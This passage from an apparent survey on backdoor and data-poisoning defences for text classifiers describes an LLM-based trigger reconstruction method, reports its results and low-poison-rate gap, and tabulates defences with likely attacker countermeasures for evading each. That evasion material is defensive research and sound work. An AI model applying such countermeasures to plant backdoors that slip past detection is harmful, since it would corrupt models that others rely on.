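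*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to reconstruct the trigger. The method first trains a classifier on the suspect data and guesses the attacker's label from the examples whose predicted probabilities change most early in training. The language model then searches texts with that label for odd patterns, inserts them into texts with other labels, and revises its guesses according to how strongly they affect the classifier. Finally, the method adds the reconstructed trigger to copies of all the training texts, keeps their labels, and retrains the classifier. This supplies the correctly labelled examples of the trigger that clean data lacks.

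Across three datasets and four kinds of trigger, the method reduced the average attack success rate from 93.3% to 14.3% and average accuracy from 91.9% to 88.6%. Accuracy fell much further in one case, from 90.6% to 70.3% on SST-2 when the trigger was a sentence structure.

But these experiments poisoned 10% to 40% of the training data. A backdoor can work with 50 poisoned examples in a dataset of tens of thousands, which would give the language model much less evidence. Zhang and colleagues did not test such low shares.

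### Attackers who adapt

Certificates do not need testing against adaptive attackers because they cover every permitted attack up to the certified number. There have been few such tests for larger attacks or for defences without a certificate. The last column gives likely countermeasures, most of which seem untested against these defences.

| Method | Main effect | Adaptive test | Likely countermeasure |
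|---|---|---|---|
| Partition voting and bagging | Raises the attacker's cost | Unnecessary within the certificate | Insert more examples |
| TextGuard | Raises the attacker's cost | Yes, and it held up | Use a trigger with many words |
| Smoothing and exact label certificates | Raises the cost of label flipping | Unnecessary within the certificate | Insert new texts |
| Clipped and noisy gradients | Lowers the impact | No | Insert more examples |
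| Early stopping | Lowers the impact | No | Repeat the phrase so that training picks it up faster |
| High-loss screening | Detects poison | Yes, and it failed | Use poison that the classifier fits easily |
| Perplexity inspection | Detects poison | Partly, with varied triggers | Write fluent text |
| Trigger reconstruction | Detects the trigger and lowers the impact | No | Use fewer poisoned examples |

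High-loss screening failed against the attack by Koh and colleagues on Enron and IMDB. Xu and colleagues tested triggers that an attacker had optimised with access to a model, but the attacker did not account for the noisy training.
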